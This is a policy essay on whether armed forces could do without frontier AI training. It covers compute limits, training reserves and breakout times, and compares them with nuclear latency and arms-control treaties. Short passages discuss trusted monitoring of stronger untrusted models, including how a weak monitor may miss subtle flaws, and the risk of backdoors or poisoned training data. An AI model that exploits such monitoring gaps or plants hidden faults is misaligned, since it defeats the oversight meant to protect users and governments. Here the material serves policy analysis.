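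The table compares estimates for several programmes with the two possible limits on training compute discussed at the start, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Apertus is a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate for Motif 3 assumes a price of $5 per chip-hour and a chip speed of 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That speed is twice the one assumed earlier because Motif 3's chips are newer. The estimate for South Korea's planned chips uses the same speed, which is probably too low.

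| Training | Operations | Lowest limit that would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Motif 3, with all experiments | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Sarvam's chips, running for six months | 2.6 × 10²⁵ at most | 10²⁶ |
| South Korea's planned 10,000 chips, running for a year | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Neither |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Neither |

A training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed the best model in South Korea's contest, which needed at most about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. South Korea could also use its planned chips under such a limit, but no single training run on them could last more than about two weeks.

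### Does a trusted model have to be a frontier model?

A ministry needs a trusted model for work where a hidden fault would do serious damage, such as writing software for weapons or summarising secret intelligence. The model has to be good enough for that work, but it doesn't have to beat every foreign model. For less sensitive work, the ministry can use a stronger foreign one.

A state could also use its own trusted model to check a stronger foreign one. The foreign model could write a program, the domestic model could look for flaws, and staff could examine anything suspicious. AI safety researchers call this "trusted monitoring". It works less well as the gap between the models grows, because a weak monitor may miss a subtle flaw written by a much stronger model. This gives a state some reason to keep its trusted model close to the frontier. If frontier training stopped everywhere, the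 gap would stop growing.

South Korea is the best evidence that officials may want more. After Mythos appeared, its ministers decided they also needed a stronger model to deal with cyber threats. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports the science minister's argument that the two programmes serve different needs. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, replies that public bodies would simply use whichever model was better. If he is right, a trusted model below the frontier would lose its users as soon as a better trusted model existed.

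But South Korea made its decision in response to frontier models that kept improving. Another academic in the same article points out that the frontier will be different next year. If frontier training were restrained, the frontier would stay fixed, and the government might eventually reach it with cheaper training methods and better data.

### When governments prefer a stronger foreign model

Singapore's national AI programme is the clearest example of a government programme that gave up training its own base model. In 2023, it trained small models from scratch for Southeast Asian languages, but it later built new versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and then on Alibaba's Qwen. The foreign models were much stronger, and using them let the programme spend its money on regional languages.

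Two other cases support this. EU agencies are testing Chinese models even though they could use Mistral's. South Korean institutions evidently disagree about using Qwen. Hanwha Systems and its university partners built their defence model on it while the government was disqualifying Naver for using parts of the same model family.

These cases don't show that a defence ministry would rely on a foreign model for its most sensitive work. Singapore's programme is civilian, the EU agencies were only testing, and the Korean team trained only on unclassified text. France's choice of Mistral is better evidence of what a defence ministry prefers, and trust seems to have mattered more in that choice than having the strongest model. Governments may well use foreign models for ordinary work and still want a domestic one in reserve.

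### Getting trust without national training

A small state can use an ally's model. Luxembourg signed a partnership with Mistral in June 2025 that involved its defence ministry, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. Using an ally's model costs far less than training one, and a state that holds the weights can keep using them after a quarrel. But the state still depends on the ally for new versions, and allies spy on each other. Mistral's ownership could also change, since it plans to go public.

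Several states could train a model together, with staff from each state monitoring the run. In 2022, more than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries helped create BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model trained on a French public supercomputer. A military version would be harder to organise because the partners would have to agree on data, costs and access, and any partner could slip poisoned documents into the shared data. European cooperation has already proved difficult on Arcadia, a more conventional project to build a command-and-control system involving Mistral. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to get EU money for Arcadia because the project seemed too French.

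A developer could instead publish its training data and records so that others can check them. Apertus and Ai2's OLMo models already come with their data. Suppose the developer saves the weights at 1,000 points during training and records the data used between them. Inspectors could repeat 20 random stages, using about 2% of the original computing, and check that they get nearly the same weights. They would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking at least one false stage if the developer had lied about 100 of them, but only a 2% chance if it had lied about one.

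Even a perfect match would show only that the developer used the published data, which could still contain poisoned documents. Most companies also want to keep their data private, because publishing would help competitors and might lead to copyright claims.

Escrow addresses the fear of losing access. The developer of a closed model deposits its weights with a third party, which releases them to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt or stops supplying the model. The customer would need to test the deposited copy, since an incomplete or outdated file would be useless. The two sides could also disagree about whether the release conditions had been met, and the developer's government might order the third party to withhold the weights. Escrow does not protect against backdoors, because the released model would still contain any hidden behaviour.

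## Can a state keep the ability to train frontier models in reserve?

A state that stopped frontier training could probably still restart it several years later. It would have the chips, staff, data and know-how from earlier runs, and running and adapting existing models would keep much of this in use. A defence official could then treat restraint as a pause that the country could end if a rival cheated. But the rival would also be able to restart, and each side might fear that the other was about to do so.

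### The nuclear precedent

A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but hasn't done so. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) describes Japan as arguably the most advanced latent state. Japan has ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors monitor its nuclear plants. However, RSIS (2026) points out that Japan has extracted plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from spent reactor fuel at its Rokkasho plant. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could build a crude weapon within a year. Some other analysts have estimated two years, and others less than six months.

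The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann explains in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* how such a reserve might discourage an attack. A state able to build nuclear weapons can threaten to acquire them if attacked, threaten to build and use a bomb during a long war, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if attacked, adding that the decision depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

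A reserve is no help in a war that ends before the weapon is ready. Iraq began a crash nuclear weapons programme in August 1990, just after it invaded Kuwait, and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991. The American-led coalition had won by the end of February.

Two proposals from the nuclear debate are closer to a restraint on frontier training, because they concern states that already have the weapons. In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell suggested that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the capacity to rebuild them. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr, whose recent work on superintelligence also favours mutual restraint, developed a similar idea called "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would rely on their ability to reassemble dismantled weapons. No nuclear power has adopted either proposal, so neither has been tested.

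### Does nuclear latency protect its owner?

Researchers disagree about this. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to build them. Comparing pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000, they found that a country with this capacity was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute in a given year, with other measured factors held constant. The result held when they separated countries with active bomb programmes from the rest.

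They call this evidence preliminary. They counted a country as latent if it had even one working plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, including small laboratory plants that were unlikely to deter anyone. Latent countries may also have had fewer disputes for reasons the statistical analysis did not account for.

Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* examined a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The two pairs of researchers measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Only a few dozen countries have ever had nuclear latency, so a change in definitions can also change the result.

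The worst form of coercion is an attack on the plants. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Whitlark and Mehta wrote in 2019 that Iran had suffered less than either country, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants too. A data centre kept ready for frontier training could also become a target. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this of any project that seems close to a monopoly.

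Latency may be more useful for bargaining than for deterrence. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) examines how South Korea, Japan and North Korea used their nuclear programmes to get concessions from the United States. South Korea tried to acquire a plutonium capability in the early 1970s to stop American troops from leaving. Japanese officials threatened to keep their civil programme unrestricted while they sought the return of Okinawa. North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to make plutonium unless it received help with energy.

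Volpe found that such threats consistently worked best around the point where a country could produce the material for a bomb. If a country has too little technology, nobody believes that it could build one, and if it has too much, nobody believes that it will stop after getting what it wants. A state with an AI training reserve would face the same problem. Its threat to resume frontier training would not be credible if it had only a few thousand chips, but its promise not to resume would be hard to believe if it had a huge cluster and a team rehearsing for the next run.

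A declared reserve seems likely to cause less alarm than one that foreign spies discover. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries that ran laboratory-scale plants openly, though this may be partly because friendly countries have less to hide.

The nuclear record therefore only modestly supports the idea that a reserve keeps its owner safe. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, accepts that countries appear to gain some deterrence from being close to having a weapon, but calls the concept "slippery".

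### What a training reserve consists of

The table gives rough judgements of how quickly each part of a reserve would decay. Nobody has measured this, because no leading developer has stopped frontier training for years and then tried to restart.

| Part of the reserve | How fast does it decay? | Does work on existing models keep it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slowly: most keep working for years, but newer ones are faster | Yes, though not always as one linked cluster |
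| Electric power | Very slowly, unless another user takes over the supply | Yes |
| Engineers | Quickly: much experience could be gone in one or two years | Partly |
| Data | Slowly, apart from recent events | Mostly |
| Code | Within a year or two, unless someone keeps it working on new chips | Partly |
| Unpublished methods | Slowly if someone wrote them down, quickly if not | Partly |

Chips are the easiest part to keep because a state would want them anyway. They could run agents that search for software flaws or translate documents, which would take much the same power supply as training. Leaving 100,000 chips idle would waste about $4.4 billion a year at the rent of $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

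A frontier training run needs fast connections between all its chips, because the chips constantly exchange results. A ministry that only runs models can manage with many small groups of chips in different places. An agreement could therefore slow a restart of frontier training by letting states keep their chips but limiting how many they connect. New methods for training across distant sites would make such a limit less effective.

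Engineers who can train frontier models are harder to keep in reserve. Fine-tuning a model on a few chips teaches them how to prepare data and spot a failing run, but not how to keep 100,000 chips working together for months. Reinforcement learning on a large open-weight model gives them experience closer to frontier training, since it can use thousands of chips and much of the same code.

Written records don't fully replace experienced staff. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had lost the knowledge of how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had since left. AI engineers with no large training runs to work on could lose their skills even sooner, because rival industries would offer them jobs.

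A reserve would also be difficult to fund. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restore after a pause. The post opposes a pause and offers little evidence for this claim, but the concern is reasonable. Companies now pay for most of the chips and staff because they expect to profit from better models. If an agreement ruled out better models, companies would still earn money by running existing ones, but a government would probably have to pay for engineers kept mainly on standby.

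### How long would a breakout take?

In nuclear policy, breakout time is an estimate of how long a country would need to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment. It leaves out the work of turning this material into a weapon. The equivalent calculation for AI gives the length of the main training run:

time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, but delays and failures reduce the cluster to 40% of its peak. Together the chips therefore perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the run would take 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds.

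Tripling the number of chips cuts this to 48 days, if the larger cluster works as efficiently. A method that reaches the same result with a quarter of the operations cuts it to 36 days on the original number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the original run takes about four years.

Before the main training run, the state also has to prepare data, reconnect its chips and make test runs. Afterwards, it has to train the model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. In the table, each of these two stages takes 60 days if an experienced team is in place. If the team has dispersed, preparation takes a year and the later training takes 120 days. All of these figures are illustrative assumptions.

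| Reserve | Preparation | Main run | Later training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, team in place | 60 days | 145 days | 60 days | 265 days |
| 300,000 chips, team in place | 60 days | 48 days | 60 days | 168 days |
| 100,000 chips, team in place, four times better methods | 60 days | 36 days | 60 days | 156 days |
| 100,000 chips, team dispersed | 365 days | 145 days | 120 days | 630 days |

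Losing the team adds a year to the total, which is much more time than tripling the chips saves. A state that wanted a useful reserve should therefore worry at least as much about keeping its staff as about its hardware. Each further addition of chips also saves less time, because chips do little to shorten the preparation.

Matching the models of late 2026 would probably take more computing than Grok 4, which dates from 2025. If the largest runs are now five times as big as Grok 4's, 100,000 chips would need about two years to complete the main run. A restraint on frontier training would at least keep the computing needed to catch up from growing further.

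A state could also skip the main run and put the best weights it already has through much more reinforcement learning, as Moonshot apparently did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This could produce a better model within a few months. An agreement that counted only the operations in a new model's first run would not cover this training.

### What continued while Anthropic waited

A recent example shows that a developer gives up little by postponing one large run. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main run for its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision.

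Most of Anthropic's other work continued, and customers kept access to its existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security projects. They still work for Anthropic, so it could presumably move them back. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected that research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

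Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The group suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei's claim sounds different, but he may have been thinking of the company's own schedule rather than when dangerous capabilities arrive.

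The group's estimates suggest that it matters more which models a company can use in its research. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even this effect is limited, because researchers can keep using their current best model, which is only slightly worse.

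These forecasts depend on a model of future progress that nobody can yet test. They also can't show what would happen if every developer stopped large runs for years, because researchers running small experiments would eventually have no new large models to improve. But the case suggests that a short halt barely weakens a training reserve. If an agreement banned large runs but allowed other research, states might spend the first months finding ways to speed up a restart.

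Outsiders may also struggle to recognise a halt. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Inspectors under an agreement would have the same difficulty, because a developer obeying the rules can look like one between training runs.

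### Insurance, or a race to restart?

A reserve makes restraint safer because it limits what a cheater can gain. Suppose one state secretly resumes training and its rival notices after some time and restarts as well. When the cheater finishes, its lead over the rival is

lead = detection time + rival's breakout time − cheater's breakout time

If both states need 265 days and the rival notices after 60, the cheater gets a 60-day lead. If the rival let its team disperse and needs 630 days, the lead grows to 425 days. A state has less reason to cheat if it expects a prompt response, and less reason to fear signing if it can respond promptly itself.

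Lifland recommends a policy that depends on such a reserve. The United States would pause AI research, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A reserve weakens that objection only if the United States would notice in time that China had restarted.

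The case against a reserve is that short breakout times leave little room for anything except a restart. The time available to talk the cheater out of it, or to impose sanctions, is

warning = cheater's breakout time − detection time

If breakout takes 265 days and other states detect it after 60, they have 205 days to act before the cheater has its model. If breakout takes 100 days, they have only 40, and if they need more than 100 days to notice, they find out after the cheater has finished. An official who expects so little warning may want to restart training in response to a rumour.

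The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about nuclear disarmament in 2009. He thought that in a world without nuclear weapons, many countries would have plans to rebuild theirs quickly and to attack each other's nuclear plants first. Every serious crisis could set off a race to rearm. In AI, ordinary maintenance could cause the same alarm. If China tested 100,000 linked chips to keep its engineers in practice, the test would look to American intelligence much like the start of a frontier training run.

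In the two formulas, the cheater's lead depends on the difference between the two states' breakout times, while the warning depends on the cheater's own breakout time. If both states needed 630 days to break out, the lead would still be 60 days, but the warning would grow to 570. As a partial answer, an agreement should therefore aim to make both breakout times equal and long, for example by keeping chips in separate clusters and requiring notice before anyone connects them.

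However, each state would have reason to secretly shorten its own breakout time, especially if it cared more about staying ahead of rivals than about having enough capability for its own needs. Even a 60-day lead could be dangerous if automated AI research made it compound. On balance, a declared, limited reserve probably makes restraint easier to accept, provided inspectors can detect a restart much faster than a state can complete one.

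### Where AI differs from nuclear latency

Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so inspectors can treat a stock of it as a warning. They can't treat a stock of AI chips the same way, because the same chips can run a chatbot for office staff or train a frontier model. Inspectors would have to check what the chips are being used for as well as count them. A large frontier training run would still be hard to hide completely, because it needs a great deal of power in one place or fast links between several places.

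A state that keeps the ability to build nuclear weapons in reserve doesn't have to match the latest designs, because even a crude bomb destroys a city. An AI reserve is more expensive to maintain, because a crude language model is of little use against a better one, so the state has to be able to produce something at least as good as what its rival is building.

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a model trained in a breakout could also be copied. Each weapon needs its own supply of bomb material, but a rival that stole the model's weights could catch up without training anything. This reduces the reward for cheating, although the cheater would guard the weights closely.

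The nuclear studies are also about countries that had never built the bomb, mostly while larger powers had it. Under a restraint on frontier training, the leading AI powers would themselves hold their training ability in reserve, while keeping their existing models. They would start with more experience of training frontier models than Japan has of nuclear weapons, and would lose much less by waiting.

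Finally, AI breakout times would shrink even if nobody cheated. Suppose chips double in speed every two years and small-scale research halves the computing needed each year. After two years, the 145-day run would need a quarter of the operations, and on chips twice as fast it would take 18 days. Research might slow down without large runs to learn from, but chip makers would still have other customers who want faster chips. The states that signed the agreement would therefore have to keep lowering the limit on training compute to preserve the same warning time.

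## Would security establishments accept giving up frontier training?

American and Chinese defence officials might accept an end to frontier training if both countries stopped and each could verify that the other had, but they are unlikely to accept stopping alone. Most other countries would give up much less, because few of them could train a frontier model.

### The argument and its hidden premise

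The case that defence ministries could do without frontier training rests on five premises, of which the fifth is easy to overlook:

1. Most of the daily work that armed forces and intelligence agencies do with language models doesn't require a frontier model.
2. Under an agreement, states could keep, adapt and run the models they already have.
3. Beyond that, frontier training mainly gives a state an advantage over its rivals.
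4. If the rivals stop too, the state no longer needs that advantage.
5. States can manage with existing models even if much better ones stop appearing.

If all five are true, defence officials have little reason to object to a general restraint.

The evidence supports the first premise well for office work but less well for large software projects. The second premise depends mostly on drafting, since weights don't wear out, although governments would need contracts that let them keep using closed models.

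The third premise is only partly true. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos. Patching also protects against criminals, so a better model would have some value even if no rival state had one. The same article describes tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, a use much closer to pure advantage over rivals. Both examples, however, involve a model that already exists, and a restraint on frontier training would keep better models from attackers as well as from the NSA.

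American security agencies also have no frontier training of their own to give up. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, calls AI a technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. But AI companies would lose their main product plan under an agreement to give up frontier training, and would probably lobby against it.

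### If everyone stops, if some may cheat, and if one state stops alone

The argument is strongest if every state able to train frontier models has stopped and believes the others have too. Even then, officials would disagree about how far apart the two sides were when they stopped.

American companies have the strongest models, so a simple freeze would preserve their lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. A common ceiling on training compute would be easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington, because Chinese companies could train up to it while American ones waited.

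Now suppose that everyone promises to stop but some officials expect cheating. An official comparing the agreement with a continued race might sign if

(1 − p) × b > p × L

Here p is the chance that a rival cheats without being stopped in time, b is the benefit of a restraint that holds, and L is the loss if the rival cheats. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the official signs only if p is below 10%. If stronger networks and a short breakout time cut the loss to three times the benefit, the limit rises to 25%. Nobody can measure b or L precisely, but under the formula officials don't need to be certain that a rival will comply. They can make an agreement acceptable by limiting the damage from cheating as well as by improving inspections.

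If the United States or China stopped alone, the fourth premise would be false. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race, also accepts in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when factories, energy and logistics also matter. That is a good argument against treating a three-month lead as decisive, but it is less reassuring about a lead that grows every year because one side has stopped.

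### Where would better open-weight models come from?

Today's open-weight models come from large training runs, so a general restraint on such runs would largely halt their progress too. Recent American restrictions on Chinese developers offer some evidence of how much new releases depend on computing power.

Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to anonymous sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of such computing.

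Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights. If closed models keep improving at the same rate, an army relying only on Moonshot would be about eight months behind by the end of a six-month release cycle and about 14 months behind by the end of a 12-month cycle.

Chinese developers face tighter limits on distillation as well as on chips. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said that better American safeguards against distillation had contributed to its delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips and Tokens* also describes developers constrained by controls on chips and model outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are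 under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. These accounts strengthen the earlier evidence that Chinese open-weight models depend partly on American frontier training.

Developers can still improve models without a new run of that size. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Under a restraint, more efficient methods would also let developers do more within the limit. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, today's best open-weight model had needed 10²⁶, and the computing required for a given result halved every year, a permitted run could match that model after about three years and four months. The supply of better models would slow drastically for some years but would not end.

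The best reply to this objection is that the fourth and fifth premises are weakest in opposite situations. If one state stops alone, it loses its lead but can keep downloading better models from countries that haven't stopped. If every state stops, few better models appear, but no state needs them to keep up with a rival, and staff can still update an old model's facts with retrieval and fine-tuning.

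This reply doesn't apply to jobs that no current model does well, such as advising leaders in a crisis. A freeze would also leave users of open weights behind agencies that hold stronger closed models. Those users would stay behind until the owners published the closed models or cheaper training methods closed the gap.

### Three times that states gave up weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty and limited American work on them to defences such as vaccines. The United States had tested and produced these weapons, but gave them up mainly because they had little military value. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Poorer countries might also have learned from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

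That makes the case a poor comparison for frontier models, which the NSA is eager to use, but it is more useful as evidence about cheating. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The United States survived the deception partly because it had kept its nuclear weapons and its defensive research. An agreement on AI could similarly let agencies keep testing their networks with existing models.

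In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, even though admirals still regarded them as the main measure of sea power. They agreed mainly because the limits also bound their rivals, and partly because a building race would be expensive. The treaty stopped most new construction for ten years and fixed each country's tonnage, with Japan allowed three tons for every five of Britain's or America's. Navies kept many of their existing ships and could strengthen them against air and submarine attack, much as states that gave up frontier training could keep and adapt existing models.

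The negotiations also show what officials might fight over. Japan refused to scrap the battleship *Mutsu*, which was just being finished, so the other powers let it keep the ship and took extra ships for themselves. A government with a large training run under way on the day of signing would probably want to finish it. American code-breakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for a lower ratio than it was demanding, so the American negotiators held out for the lower one. Intelligence agencies would have the same reason to want their best tools during talks on AI.

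The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is the closest of these precedents to a restraint on frontier training, and it lasted nearly 15 years. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed in those instead of battleships. States that stopped large training runs might likewise spend more on reinforcement learning on existing models or on chips to run them. Battleships are also easier to count than training runs. Japanese naval officers resented their country's lower ratio, and Japan withdrew at the end of 1936, which supports Salib's warning about an agreement that keeps one side permanently behind.

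Protection by others mattered most for American allies that gave up nuclear weapons. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make them on its territory, as part of the agreements that brought it into NATO. South Korea abandoned a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under heavy American pressure, and American troops stayed in the country. Ukraine, which had no such alliance, agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances that did not oblige anyone to defend it. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

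An ally that gave up frontier training would need a promise of access to good models and of help against attacks on its networks. Such a promise would not suit the United States or China, since neither would rely on the other for protection.

### What officials have said

American defence officials have rejected pauses for years. In May 2023, when some researchers and executives wanted a six-month pause, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). The White House's 2025 AI plan, which Klare quotes, described a race for "global dominance". A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 referred to "the AI arms race" in a passage on how to design computer systems. Singh (2026) argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memorandum treats the race as a settled fact.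 The presidential memorandum of June made overmatch an official aim.

None of these statements is about a verified agreement in which China also stops. The AI officer's objection to "unilateral disarmament" does not rule out supporting such an agreement, but it is not evidence of support either.

Talks between the United States and China on AI have moved quickly but have not reached limits on training. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that talks planned for September were to be the first of their kind under the Trump administration.

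At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported no major breakthrough. Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted as opposition to new safeguards. Xi said AI should always remain under human control.

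The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

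A rule about human involvement limits how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes, so it is weak evidence that either side would stop training. The new channels could still be useful to a later agreement. If American satellites spotted what looked like a forbidden training site, for example, officials could ask about it before deciding whether to restart their own training. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (June 2026), a Chinese academic assessment, said that military AI lacked a mature system of crisis communication and that one country's rapid adoption would push others to catch up.

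Distrust may be harder to overcome in Beijing than these talks suggest. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing ground, and expected it to tighten its controls further. The United States tightened chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a limit on training was another way to hold their country back. A limit that bound American companies first would answer that suspicion most convincingly, because they train the largest models.

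### What proposed agreements offer armed forces

Some proposals would slow frontier training instead of ending it, which would be easier for a defence ministry to accept because armed forces would still get better models, only later. In July 2026, staff from several leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement now and adding that progress would still seem fast.

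Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if all slowed down but each gains by continuing. States face a similar problem, but no authority can make the United States and China slow down the way a government can with companies in its own country.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres that each can build. Large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can see, so inspectors might not have to enter secret buildings. But existing data centres could still train frontier models. The cap would also restrict the chips that armed forces want for running models, which they are supposed to be able to keep doing if they give up frontier training.

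*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a closer fit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used in training, prohibit dangerous research, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The provision that would matter most to a defence ministry is the one preserving access to current AI applications, though the abstract mentions no special terms for armed forces.

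Monitoring chip use would be a serious problem for spy agencies, which could not let foreign inspectors watch them search intercepted messages. An agreement could exempt small military clusters. A hundred chips at the speed assumed earlier could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly an eighth of a limit of 10²⁵. That is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs, but too little for a frontier run. The agreement would also have to limit the number of exempt clusters, because a state could cheat by combining many of them.

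However, a hundred chips could not run large models for a whole army. Larger military sites would need checks that reveal little about the work inside, such as measuring power use or the speed of connections between groups of chips. Defence officials would probably also want a written right to keep and adapt existing models, and a right to withdraw if another state resumed training.

### Why middle powers face a different choice

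Countries such as South Korea, France and India would lose less than the United States and China, because they already depend on others for the most capable models, and their own models would stop falling further behind. Their main loss would be the better open-weight models that competition between American and Chinese companies now regularly produces.

Allied armies are not guaranteed access to American frontier models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that covered every foreign country and all foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic then disabled access to them worldwide, according to Fudan University. An allied army that used either model through Anthropic's servers would have suddenly lost access, although the ban was temporary.

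A middle power might object that an agreement written by the United States and China would lock in its inferiority. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty drew the same complaint, and it offered states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The two countries could offer something similar by publishing some of their existing closed models. Neither could take the weights back afterwards, which would make this access unusually dependable. But each would also be giving its main rival the models, some of which are good at breaking into computers.

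China could make such an offer to existing partners. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. American allies would probably look to Washington, although the June ban would give them reason to ask for weights they could run on their own machines instead of access to a service.

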